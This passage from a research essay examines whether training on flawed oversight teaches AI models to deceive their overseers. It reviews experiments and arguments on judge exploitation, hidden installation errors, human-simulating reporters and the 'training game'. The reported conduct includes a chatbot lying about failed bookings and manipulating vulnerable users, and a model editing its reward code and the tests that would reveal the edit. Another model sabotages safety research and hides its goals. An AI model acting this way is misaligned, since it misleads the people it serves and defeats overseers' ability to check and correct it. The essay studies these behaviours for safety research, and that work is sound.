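H would spot an exploit like the curly bracket within minutes if it appeared in place of a transit budget. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studies errors closer to those that should worry an amplified overseer, because nobody planted the exploits and they look like honest work.

Wang trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, no pair's average accuracy on new problems ever rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judge's acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it. For the smaller policy, after 150 steps:

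| Judge | Accuracy, before and after | Acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

In one example, the strongest Qwen judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about how many pictures three children had drawn. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that the children had made 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. Only the last line was wrong, and it was worded as confidently as the others.

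To check whether the training recipe was simply too weak to teach these models any mathematics, Wang repeated it with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge does seem to have caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve may have nothing to do with the judge. A weak recipe is less likely to explain the smaller policy's collapse under the weaker judges, since its accuracy stayed at about 32% when the reward was correct.

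A developer watching the training runs might have missed all this. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, at least for a while. In the four pairs that Wang examined, most of the rise came from the policy more consistently giving answers it was already likely to give, and those answers improved little or not at all.

### Does a better judge solve the problem?

Wang mainly asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. The answer matters a good deal for iterated amplification. If exploitation depends on the judge's ability, each round's stronger overseer should be harder to fool, even though it faces a stronger model. If it depends on the lead, the overseer has to stay ahead by enough in every round.

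The results suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. In one comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy was paired with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first judge had the larger lead over its policy, but the policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were also less thoroughly fooled by the end. But Wang concludes that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so judges that are clearly less able than their policies remain almost untested here.

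Even the best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, became much less reliable as the smaller policy trained. It accepted 16% of that policy's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training, although the judge itself had not changed.

Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. He says he checked the results, and the paper lists its failed checks and departures from plan, but it would be good for someone else to repeat the work.

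### An attack without an attacker

Neither experiment requires a policy that is trying to fool anyone. Wei Dai had raised the possibility that a policy could fool an overseer without trying to, in an exchange with Hubinger about how an overseer might defend itself.

Such a defence might work if the overseer can inspect the model's reasoning and spot a planned attack before it succeeds. Dai objected that the training process can find an attack that the model never planned. The model might follow a line of thought that has nothing to do with the overseer but triggers a flaw in its evaluation, because thinking this way scored well in training. In that case, an overseer who searches the model's thoughts for hostile plans will find none, since training found the flaw without the model reasoning about it.

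Dai gave a more everyday example in a discussion with Christiano. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries various ways to protect a network. One of them happens to make the detector report no attack while one is under way. If the person repeats whatever seemed to work, they will use that method more and more while sincerely trying to protect the network.

Hubinger agreed that the concern was real. His main reply was that training is slow and continuous, so an amplified copy of an earlier model could inspect the sequence of later models, find the point where an attack began to develop, and retrain from just before it. He also expected the training process to be much less clever than the model, and thought that an overseer who knows everything the model knows would be immune to many natural attacks. If the overseer was merely unsure about a model, developers could retrain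 it to be more transparent.

Dai was not satisfied. He argued that even a dumb search can eventually find every attack if it has enough computing power, and that future training methods may be smarter. The overseer also isn't very clever in the early rounds, and ruling out one class of attack does little good if others remain.

The two had partly been discussing different schemes. Hubinger meant a model that learns its answers by imitation, with a separate training signal for transparency. Dai thought the plan was to train the answers with RL too, which lets the model exploit any flaw in how the overseer evaluates them. Hubinger mostly agreed that this was harder, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation.

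The later experiments partly support both positions. Lyu and colleagues found that a pattern was typically rewarded several hundred times before it took hold, and that the step at which this happened was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. This is the gradual, even predictable, process that Hubinger counted on, and an overseer who checked every ten steps could have caught it, but only by recognising it as an exploit. Hubinger conceded that his defence fails if the model can easily reach a convincing exploit without first doing anything that looks unacceptable. Two examples seem to fit that description: a wrong sum at the end of a sound solution, and a budget that first omits one cable and then a few more, if H's team doesn't know that cables belong in it.

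### What small models and planted exploits leave open

The two experiments give premise 2 solid support, but in a narrow setting. Both trained policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics for a few hundred steps, without a KL penalty. Larger models might be better at honest work, in which case an exploit would have to earn more reward for training to favor it. They might also produce a wider range of subtle errors, including kinds that researchers haven't thought to count.

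The planting matters most in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where the policy never exploited the judge in 300 steps without it. Their results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a model will exploit first than of how often exploitation arises on its own. The effect of the planted dose also fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$). Some judges made few errors that the policy could exploit. One accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Wang's policies needed no planting, probably because a small model often makes arithmetic errors and a judge without the correct answer misses many of them.

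In both studies the judge was a single model working alone. An amplified overseer could have asked another copy of itself to add the three numbers, which would probably have caught the error. Neither study tests whether such help would make the overseer accept every flawed pattern rarely enough to keep that pattern's exposure negligible. The researchers could count the exploits because they had the right answers to the math problems. For a transit budget, they would have had only the overseer's judgments, which would have become more favorable throughout training.

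## From exploiting an error to deceiving the overseer

A policy can print a lone curly bracket that wins a judge's approval without knowing that the judge exists. Premise 3 is the larger claim that rewards for exploiting an overseer's errors favour policies that track what the overseer will believe over policies that do the task. This is hard to assess from scores alone, because very different policies can produce the same approved budget.

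### Four ways to profit from one mistake

Suppose again that H's team doesn't know about the pipes and cables under the streets, and approves a transit budget that leaves them out.

The model may have forgotten them. It based the budget on projects in open country, nobody noticed the omission, and the budget scored well. In that case, the output benefited from the overseer's error by chance.

After enough such rewards, the policy habitually omits one heading. Training has shaped the budgets to look right to H's team, but the policy may have learned only a tendency to skip that heading and may contain no information about H's team.

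A policy that models its overseer predicts what H's team will believe after reading the budget, and omits the pipes because of that prediction. If the team had been worse at assessing depots, the policy would have underpriced the depot instead.

A policy may also hide that it does this. When H asks how it chose the headings, it cites standard practice, and it includes the pipes whenever it detects signs that an auditor will also read the budget. H's team then has false beliefs about both the cost and how the policy arrived at it.

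H can fix forgetfulness with a reminder, and a habit with a reminder and some retraining. If the policy models its overseer, however, a reminder may only move the shortfall elsewhere. If the policy also hides its methods, H may never learn that a reminder is needed.

### Moving the blind spot

The internal differences between these policies should show in their behaviour if developers move the overseer's blind spot without retraining the policies. For example, developers could attach a memo to each request saying that an engineer has joined H's team to check pipes and cables, and that the only person who understood depots has left, so nobody will check the depot.

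| Policy | Pipes and cables | Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets some costs | Probably includes them, after the reminder | Prices it as before |
| Habitually omits the pipes | Still omits them | Prices it as before |
| Predicts what H's team will believe | Includes them | Underprices it |

The depot's lower cost matters most here because the memo gives no honest reason for it. An honest policy might include the pipes simply because the memo reminded it of them.

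If the depot's price doesn't change, that is weaker evidence, because the policy may not have believed the memo, or it may have recognised a test and priced everything correctly. The new blind spot must also be one the policy never met in training. Suppose 50 reviewers take turns, each with a different weakness, and every request names the reviewer. Training could teach the policy 50 separate habits, each triggered by a name, and it would seem to follow the blind spot from one reviewer to the next without predicting anyone's beliefs. To distinguish these habits from predicting beliefs, the test could add a 51st reviewer whose weakness appears only in a memo.

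The test helps with a well-known early case, a simulated robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). RL trained the robot against a reward model fitted to a person's choices between pairs of short clips. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

If someone had moved the camera to the side, this robot almost certainly wouldn't have moved its hand into the new line of sight, as a robot that modelled its overseer would have. It had learned a hand position that earned reward, and it didn't need to represent a camera or a viewer to learn that. The evaluators would have seen the gap from the new angle, and the robot would have needed more training to find another misleading position. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made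 depth easier to judge. It describes such policies as tricking the evaluators. That fairly describes the effect, but the hand position seems to have been an output shaped to look right.

Now suppose a planner writes several reports on a new line and can read the review schedule. The reviewer will check the costs and the timetable but not the ground survey, so the planner writes an optimistic survey, which justifies a lower price for the tunnels. When a new schedule gives the survey to an expert and drops the timetable, the planner makes the timetable optimistic instead. This planner is modelling its overseer, even if it never lies about its methods. It would be hiding what it does only if it went further, perhaps by inventing an engineering reason for the optimistic survey when asked about it.

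### Deception without intent

Some definitions of deception ignore what happens inside the policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RL from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what the policy does. For each course of events, let $G$ be its real value and $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator expects from what they can see. The evaluator can err in two directions:

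$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\mathrm{obs}}).$$

The overestimation error is $E^+$ and the underestimation error is $E^-$. A bar over either one means its average under the policy. A policy $\pi$ has real average value $J(\pi)$ and apparent average value $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$. It shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it looks better (higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$) and the evaluator overestimates it more (higher $\bar{E}^+$).

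In their main example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for general computing. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA in the normal way, so that the log records any failure, or add a few characters to the command to discard error messages. The log shows a success either way. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after installing the drivers.

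Installing the drivers alone is worth 1, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation after the drivers is worth −4. Hiding the failure subtracts a further penalty $r$, here 1, for a total of −5. If the installation works half the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure, a silent log looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so hiding errors looks better on average than logging them, although it is actually worse.

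Logging a failure looks better to the evaluator than hiding it if the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is above $5/(5+r)$, or about 83% in this example. But an evaluator this suspicious also distrusts logs that are silent because there was no failure to report. The right half of the table shows what happens if the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure and the installation works only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the drivers.

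| Agent | Real value (works 50%) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | Real value (works 10%) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The suspicious evaluator favours an agent that attempts an installation likely to fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The agent reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it, but performs worse as a result.

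They also prove that if the evaluator always sees the same thing when the same events happen, any policy that wins by looking best without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Since $G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, averaging gives

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

If a policy scores higher than the truly best one on $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but lower on $J$, the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than it does the best policy. In small simulations of the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

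This is good evidence that an evaluator that sees part of what happens can reward an agent for giving it false beliefs, but it only partly supports premise 3. The agent that hides errors doesn't need a model of the evaluator. It could add the same few characters to every command, and keep doing so even after the evaluator started reading a second log. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and an optimal policy, so it shows which behaviour the feedback favours but not whether a training run would find it.

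The analysis also holds the evaluator's beliefs fixed. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would judge it correctly on average. Such an evaluator would know that a silent log from this agent always means a failure, so the agent would no longer benefit from hiding failures. Real overseers don't know the policy that well, particularly while training is still changing it.

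### Learning what people would say

An argument about AI systems that answer questions comes closer to premise 3, because it concerns what a model learns to compute. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated equipment. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after each possible series of actions. To predict that the camera will show a safe diamond, it may have to work out that a thief will tamper with the camera. Developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using people's answers as labels.

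The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions. They agree whenever the person would be right. If the thief's tampering would fool the person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

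Now suppose people label 10,000 videos, and clever tampering fools them in 10. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels on those 10 videos, while the human simulator's answers match every label. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the simulator, even though people were right 99.9% of the time. As before, only systematic mistakes have this effect.

The human simulator has a general way of working out what people believe, so if a thief invents a new kind of tampering that fools people, it will give their wrong answer without any retraining. But the 10 mistakes might all involve the same camera trick. A direct translator with a single exception for that trick would then match the labels equally well, and the exception wouldn't generalise to new kinds of tampering.

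The argument also applies to a policy that writes budgets for H's team to score. The true cost of a budget line affects the score only by changing what the team believes about that line. Modeling the team's beliefs therefore helps the policy with every budget, while knowing the true cost helps only where the team could detect an error.

### The training game

Ajeya Cotra has extended this kind of argument to models that plan. She imagines a company training one very capable model on many tasks, largely with human ratings. The model knows it is being trained and understands its raters, including the mistakes they tend to make. Cotra compares two models that this training might produce. One is simply honest and obedient. The other does whatever will score best, which she calls "playing the training game." It is usually honest too, because honesty usually scores well.

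But raters are sometimes wrong. If the medieval Church had trained such a model, the model would have scored better by not saying that the Earth moves round the Sun. Suppose deceit beats honesty on 1% of tasks, where it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.9. The model that plays the training game then averages 0.005 more than the honest one. The difference is small, but the honest model never scores higher on any task, because the other model is also honest wherever honesty scores best. The honest model could only tie if developers removed every case in which the other model can detect that deceit would score higher.

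Correcting the model doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it has 100 ways to mislead H's team, and the developers discover 90 of them and penalise those. The penalties are equally consistent with learning not to mislead people and learning not to mislead people who will notice. The 10 remaining methods still earn rewards, which favours deceit that people don't notice. Better checking would leave fewer of these methods and reduce the reward for deceit, but those that remained would be harder to spot.

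Corrections can also reward a model for hiding its behavior. If raters mark down any sign that a model is tailoring its answers to please them, the model can still score well by doing so in ways they don't notice.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann call this sort of behaviour situationally aware reward hacking. The policy uses what it knows about its situation, including what its supervisors can check, to decide when to exploit the reward. Since it behaves well wherever it expects a check, passing checks is weak evidence that it is honest.

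Cotra also argues that such a model would probably try to take control from people if developers took only the obvious precautions. Premise 3 doesn't depend on that claim, but it does require training to favour the model that predicts its raters, and there are several reasons to doubt that training does this.

### A handful of tricks might score as well

If H's team has five fixed blind spots, an AI that learns one habit to exploit each can earn nearly as much reward as an AI that learns a complete model of the team. The habits may well be easier to learn than the complete model. So premise 3 looks weakest when the tasks are narrow and the overseer stays the same.

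The advantage of being able to work out what an overseer will miss seems greater when the overseer keeps changing, as it does at least once a round in iterated amplification. A new habit needs many rewards before it takes hold, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, so a policy that depends on habits has to start again whenever developers block one. A policy that can work out what the new overseer will miss loses much less.

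But training rewards a policy only for exploits it has already found, not for those it would find after the next change. It will therefore favor predicting the overseer over relying on habits only if changes happen often enough during training for prediction to earn more reward overall.

The model may also get much of this ability from learning to predict text, since doing that well requires learning a good deal about what readers notice and believe. Similarly, the predictor in Christiano and colleagues' vault example needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and they think a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. Their argument doesn't depend on this reuse, because they expect that a reporter could learn to simulate people on its own.

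### Caring about the grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a policy trained by a grader doesn't have to end up caring about the grader. With Garrett Baker, he describes two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One learns to value hard work, while the other learns to value whatever she would evaluate as hard work. As they become cleverer, only the second has a reason to search for flaws in her judgment. Turner thinks it is hopeless to build an AI like the second child and then try to give it a grader without flaws. But training with a grader doesn't have to produce such an AI, in his view, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded output rather than giving the policy a goal.

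So when H's team approves a well-chosen route, training strengthens the reasoning behind it. A policy could receive thousands of approvals this way and end up caring about good transit but not about H's opinion.

This is a good objection to the inference that a policy selected for approval must want approval, but Premise 3 doesn't need that inference. When H's team approves a budget that is too low, training strengthens whatever made it low, whether the model forgot the pipes or reasoned that nobody reads the annexes. This happens whether or not the model values approval for its own sake. A policy could care mainly about getting the line built and still mislead H's team, because the line needs the team's approval.

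Turner's objection makes the premise less general, because how strongly training favours predicting the overseer depends on how often the model is thinking about the overseer's beliefs when it benefits from an error. Cotra's broader reply is that a model with almost any other aim would still have reason to score well while people control its training. But this assumes that the model plans around its own training, which is a much stronger assumption than premise 3 requires.

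### Deceit has to happen before training can reward it

An exploit that the model almost never produces is unlikely to spread, and elaborate deceit might start out extremely rare. Suppose a convincing false budget needs a low total, an annex that explains away the gap, a reassuring summary and consistent answers to H's questions. If each appears independently in 1% of budgets, all four appear together in one budget in 100 million. If H's team also catches the incomplete versions and marks them down, training will steer the model away before it produces a complete one.

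But a model can learn to deceive gradually. A good budget anticipates its readers' questions, and H's team is right to reward that. A model that has learned to predict those questions can shorten its discussion of a cost that nobody asks about, then reduce it to a single line, then leave it out. Each version scores at least as well as the last, as long as the team doesn't notice what is missing. The model could therefore learn to predict its overseer through honest work, and later use the same skill to exploit an error.

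This gradual route seems less likely to produce a policy that hides its methods. A false account of how the model chose its headings gets no reward until someone asks for such accounts and scores them. If H's team then catches most of the model's first clumsy lies, it may stop better ones from developing, but if it misses enough of them, its questions will train the model to lie about itself.

### Honesty may be simpler, or may come first

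Training might also favour honesty for reasons unrelated to the score. If training tends to find simple solutions, and direct translation is simpler than simulating a person, an honest reporter could survive some mistaken labels. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 100 more bits to describe than the direct translator, and that the translator is penalised 10 bits for each mistaken label it fails to match. Ten systematic mistakes would cancel the translator's advantage. If people make one such mistake in every 1,000 labels, that happens after 10,000 labels, and more labels of the same quality would further favour the simulator.

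Christiano and colleagues describe this margin by how fast a model learns. If it takes 10,000 examples to learn the honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They think developers have promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and worry more about whether training favors the honest reporter to begin with.

One of their examples suggests that a direct translator might not be simpler than a human simulator. It uses the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The AI tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and describe what they see as a few kinds of object. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator only has to store people's rules for how the objects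 behave. As the objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells but the rules grow more slowly, so the simulator can end up simpler.

It is also hard to design a reward that favours the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the direct translator reads its answers from that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the predictor's state as a random number to choose among the situations that a person would think possible. Its answers then vary with the state, but they still reflect what the person would believe.

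A language model might instead be honest because earlier training made it so. A model that already writes complete budgets rarely omits anything, so training has few omissions to reinforce. Cotra thinks it would be unwise to count on this, because the same training would have to be powerful enough to make the model extremely capable, yet too weak to move it to a strategy that consistently scores better. Her argument is stronger when deceit raises the score often and by a large amount. In the earlier example it added only 0.005 to the average score, and a training run could easily end before such a small advantage had much effect. Experiments are needed to find out how much an honest model can be rewarded for exploitation before it becomes dishonest, especially experiments that reward a model for exploiting one flaw and then look for dishonesty elsewhere.

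## Experiments on what models learn from flawed rewards

Researchers have run several experiments of this kind since 2024. Some test the more basic question of whether a flawed reward makes a model better at misleading the people who judge it. Others reward a model for one exploit and then look for misconduct that earned no reward. Evidence on whether misconduct spreads matters more for premise 3, because a model that has learned only a few rewarded habits should behave normally everywhere else.

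### Convincing people of wrong answers

The mathematics experiments described earlier used AI models as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RL from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another of the same size to solve programming problems.

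Both tasks have known right answers, but Wen and colleagues based the rewards on imitations of human judgment instead. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because they had seen people check programs with a few simple tests.

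Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | All outputs that people misjudged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
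| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, although the models were hardly any more accurate. The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

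The passage model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsense, and people found its later inventions more convincing. The coding model began to write tangled, hard-to-read programs, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

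As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead people because of flaws in the reward rather than because of RL in general.

The control is more convincing for programs than for passages. It rewarded only the choice of answer on the passages, so nothing in training improved the arguments. Evaluators often found these arguments weak and answered that they were unsure. A model rewarded by a perfect judge of arguments might have become more persuasive in general, including when it was wrong.

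Even taken at face value, the results don't show that the models learned to predict people. The coding model learned to pass easy tests, which are the kind people write. A model can fool people that way without representing who is checking, as the robot hand did when it only seemed to grasp objects. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, but they didn't check this by giving it evaluators with different habits.

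They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever they gave it a secret signal, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained coding model. The detector may have been too crude, or the coding model may have had no internal sign of deceit to find because it didn't represent its programs as wrong.

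### What a re-examination found

Later work has cast doubt on the passage experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that when they reran the original code to build on the work, the resulting model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

The code turned out to cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens (words or parts of words), though the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used another model to compare the cut passages with the full ones. By its assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models lacked the information to identify a correct answer, so the policy could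 raise its score only by sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. This time reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

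Chandna and colleagues ran one more version, which kept the newer model and the reasoning but hid the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it didn't show the pattern they define as reward hacking, in which accuracy falls while the reward rises. They conclude that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original hacking. This last run seems to support a weaker conclusion, that the missing passages explain why the model couldn't improve, while the newer model or the added reasoning was enough to stop it from getting worse.

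The re-examination also covers only one of the three set-ups in the table, and no people judged the new outputs, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers of the model that reached 72% were more persuasive than before. The coding experiment had a milder form of the same fault. Its code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the length of solutions may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics write in the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the coding result. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the best evidence left from the original study.

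Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that many developers cut long inputs, and that they hid the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read them. Some oversight does work this way, and H's team would also have to judge plans that it can't fully check. But this makes the passage experiment a study of overseers who can't check everything, whereas the original paper had presented it as ordinary RLHF.

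The two studies are consistent with the earlier result that exploitation depends on how much reward honest work earns. With the passages hidden, an honest attempt had about an even chance of being right, and the judge couldn't tell whether it was. When the model could work out the right answer and the judge could recognise it, the model learned to give that answer, even though the reward model was still imperfect.

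### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

The critics agree that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had earlier helped lead a study that found severe effects when the approval comes from a model's own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every situation.

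In one situation, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings to a chatbot that admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another situation, users consulted the chatbot as they would a therapist and described a temptation such as taking drugs. The researchers arranged for only 2% of the users to reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. After training, it encouraged those users and gave sensible advice to the rest. It told them apart by short background descriptions, some of which hinted that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect remained without such hints, as long as the descriptions differed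 in some way.

The chatbot learned more than a single habit, since it adapted its answer to the person who would rate it. It can't simply have memorised a list of names, because the descriptions varied from user to user. But there were only two kinds of user, and both appeared throughout training, so it could have just learned to tell them apart and switch between two behaviours. Only a test on a user with a new weakness, like the fifty-first reviewer described earlier, could show whether it was predicting beliefs.

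Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit, their policy adopted another. Both policies found the replacement through more training, so neither result shows that a policy could have predicted what the new check would miss.

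Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but the chatbot kept giving harmful advice. When only 2% of users could be manipulated, the trained chatbot scored no worse on these tests than the original.

The researchers then asked the chatbot to reason in private before replying, which it hadn't done in training. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. If the chatbot's reasoning was faithful, an overseer who searched it for malice would usually have found concern for the user instead.

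The study used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them exploitable. They argue that a small minority of real users probably does reward bad advice, and the 2% result requires only such a minority. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. This protection seems weaker in iterated amplification, where much of the overseer consists of copies of a slightly older model. The new model may be able to predict well what those copies overlook.

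### From flattery to editing the reward

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often spread from one of their situations to others. An earlier study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), focused on this kind of spread. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. The model could score well on the first task by agreeing with a user's political views, and on a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.

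The researchers then gave the model a task it had never trained on, in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the reward code in 100,000 attempts.

When the researchers trained the model to stop exploiting the early tasks, it tampered with its reward less often but didn't stop entirely. So some of what it had learned from flattery and false checklists carried over to a new kind of misconduct, and correcting the original misconduct didn't fully undo this. Premise 3 predicts this pattern.

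But the researchers chose tasks that led the model step by step from mild exploits to serious ones, and they gave it a hidden place to reason. Wen and colleagues count the study among those that deliberately produce bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues note that the tampering was rare. The results are good evidence that mild exploits can lead to serious ones, but weak evidence that this will happen when an overseer makes ordinary mistakes.

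### Cheating in real coding environments

In November 2025 some of the same researchers reported much larger effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They used coding tasks from Anthropic's actual model training, selecting ones they knew a model could cheat on. For example, a program could stop early and send a signal that the testing system treated as a pass on every test. Before RL, they gave the model documents describing such tricks so that it would discover them quickly.

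The model learned to cheat, as intended. At about the point in training when it began cheating regularly, it also did much worse on a range of tests for other kinds of misconduct, none of which had been rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a research project for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When simply asked what its goals were, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to hide its real goals behind an acceptable answer.

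The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat-like questions. Afterwards, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own, such as coding. This may be worse for a developer than no improvement, because the problem would seem to be gone in a short conversation with the model.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw a conclusion very similar to premise 3 in their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that the model then applies this strategy elsewhere. This could explain the coding results, but sabotage doesn't obviously follow from learning more about a grader. The model may instead have learned that it is the sort of system that cheats,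 and then behaved as it predicted such a system would.

### When the developers permit the exploit

Another experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues favours the self-image explanation. They repeated the training but told the model in its instructions that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, or even asked it to cheat. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases and earned the same reward for it, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

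This technique is called inoculation prompting. Other groups had used it to keep unwanted habits from spreading after ordinary fine-tuning. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) summarises that work as showing that when training ties a behaviour to a cue, the model learns it as a response to the cue and not as a general trait.

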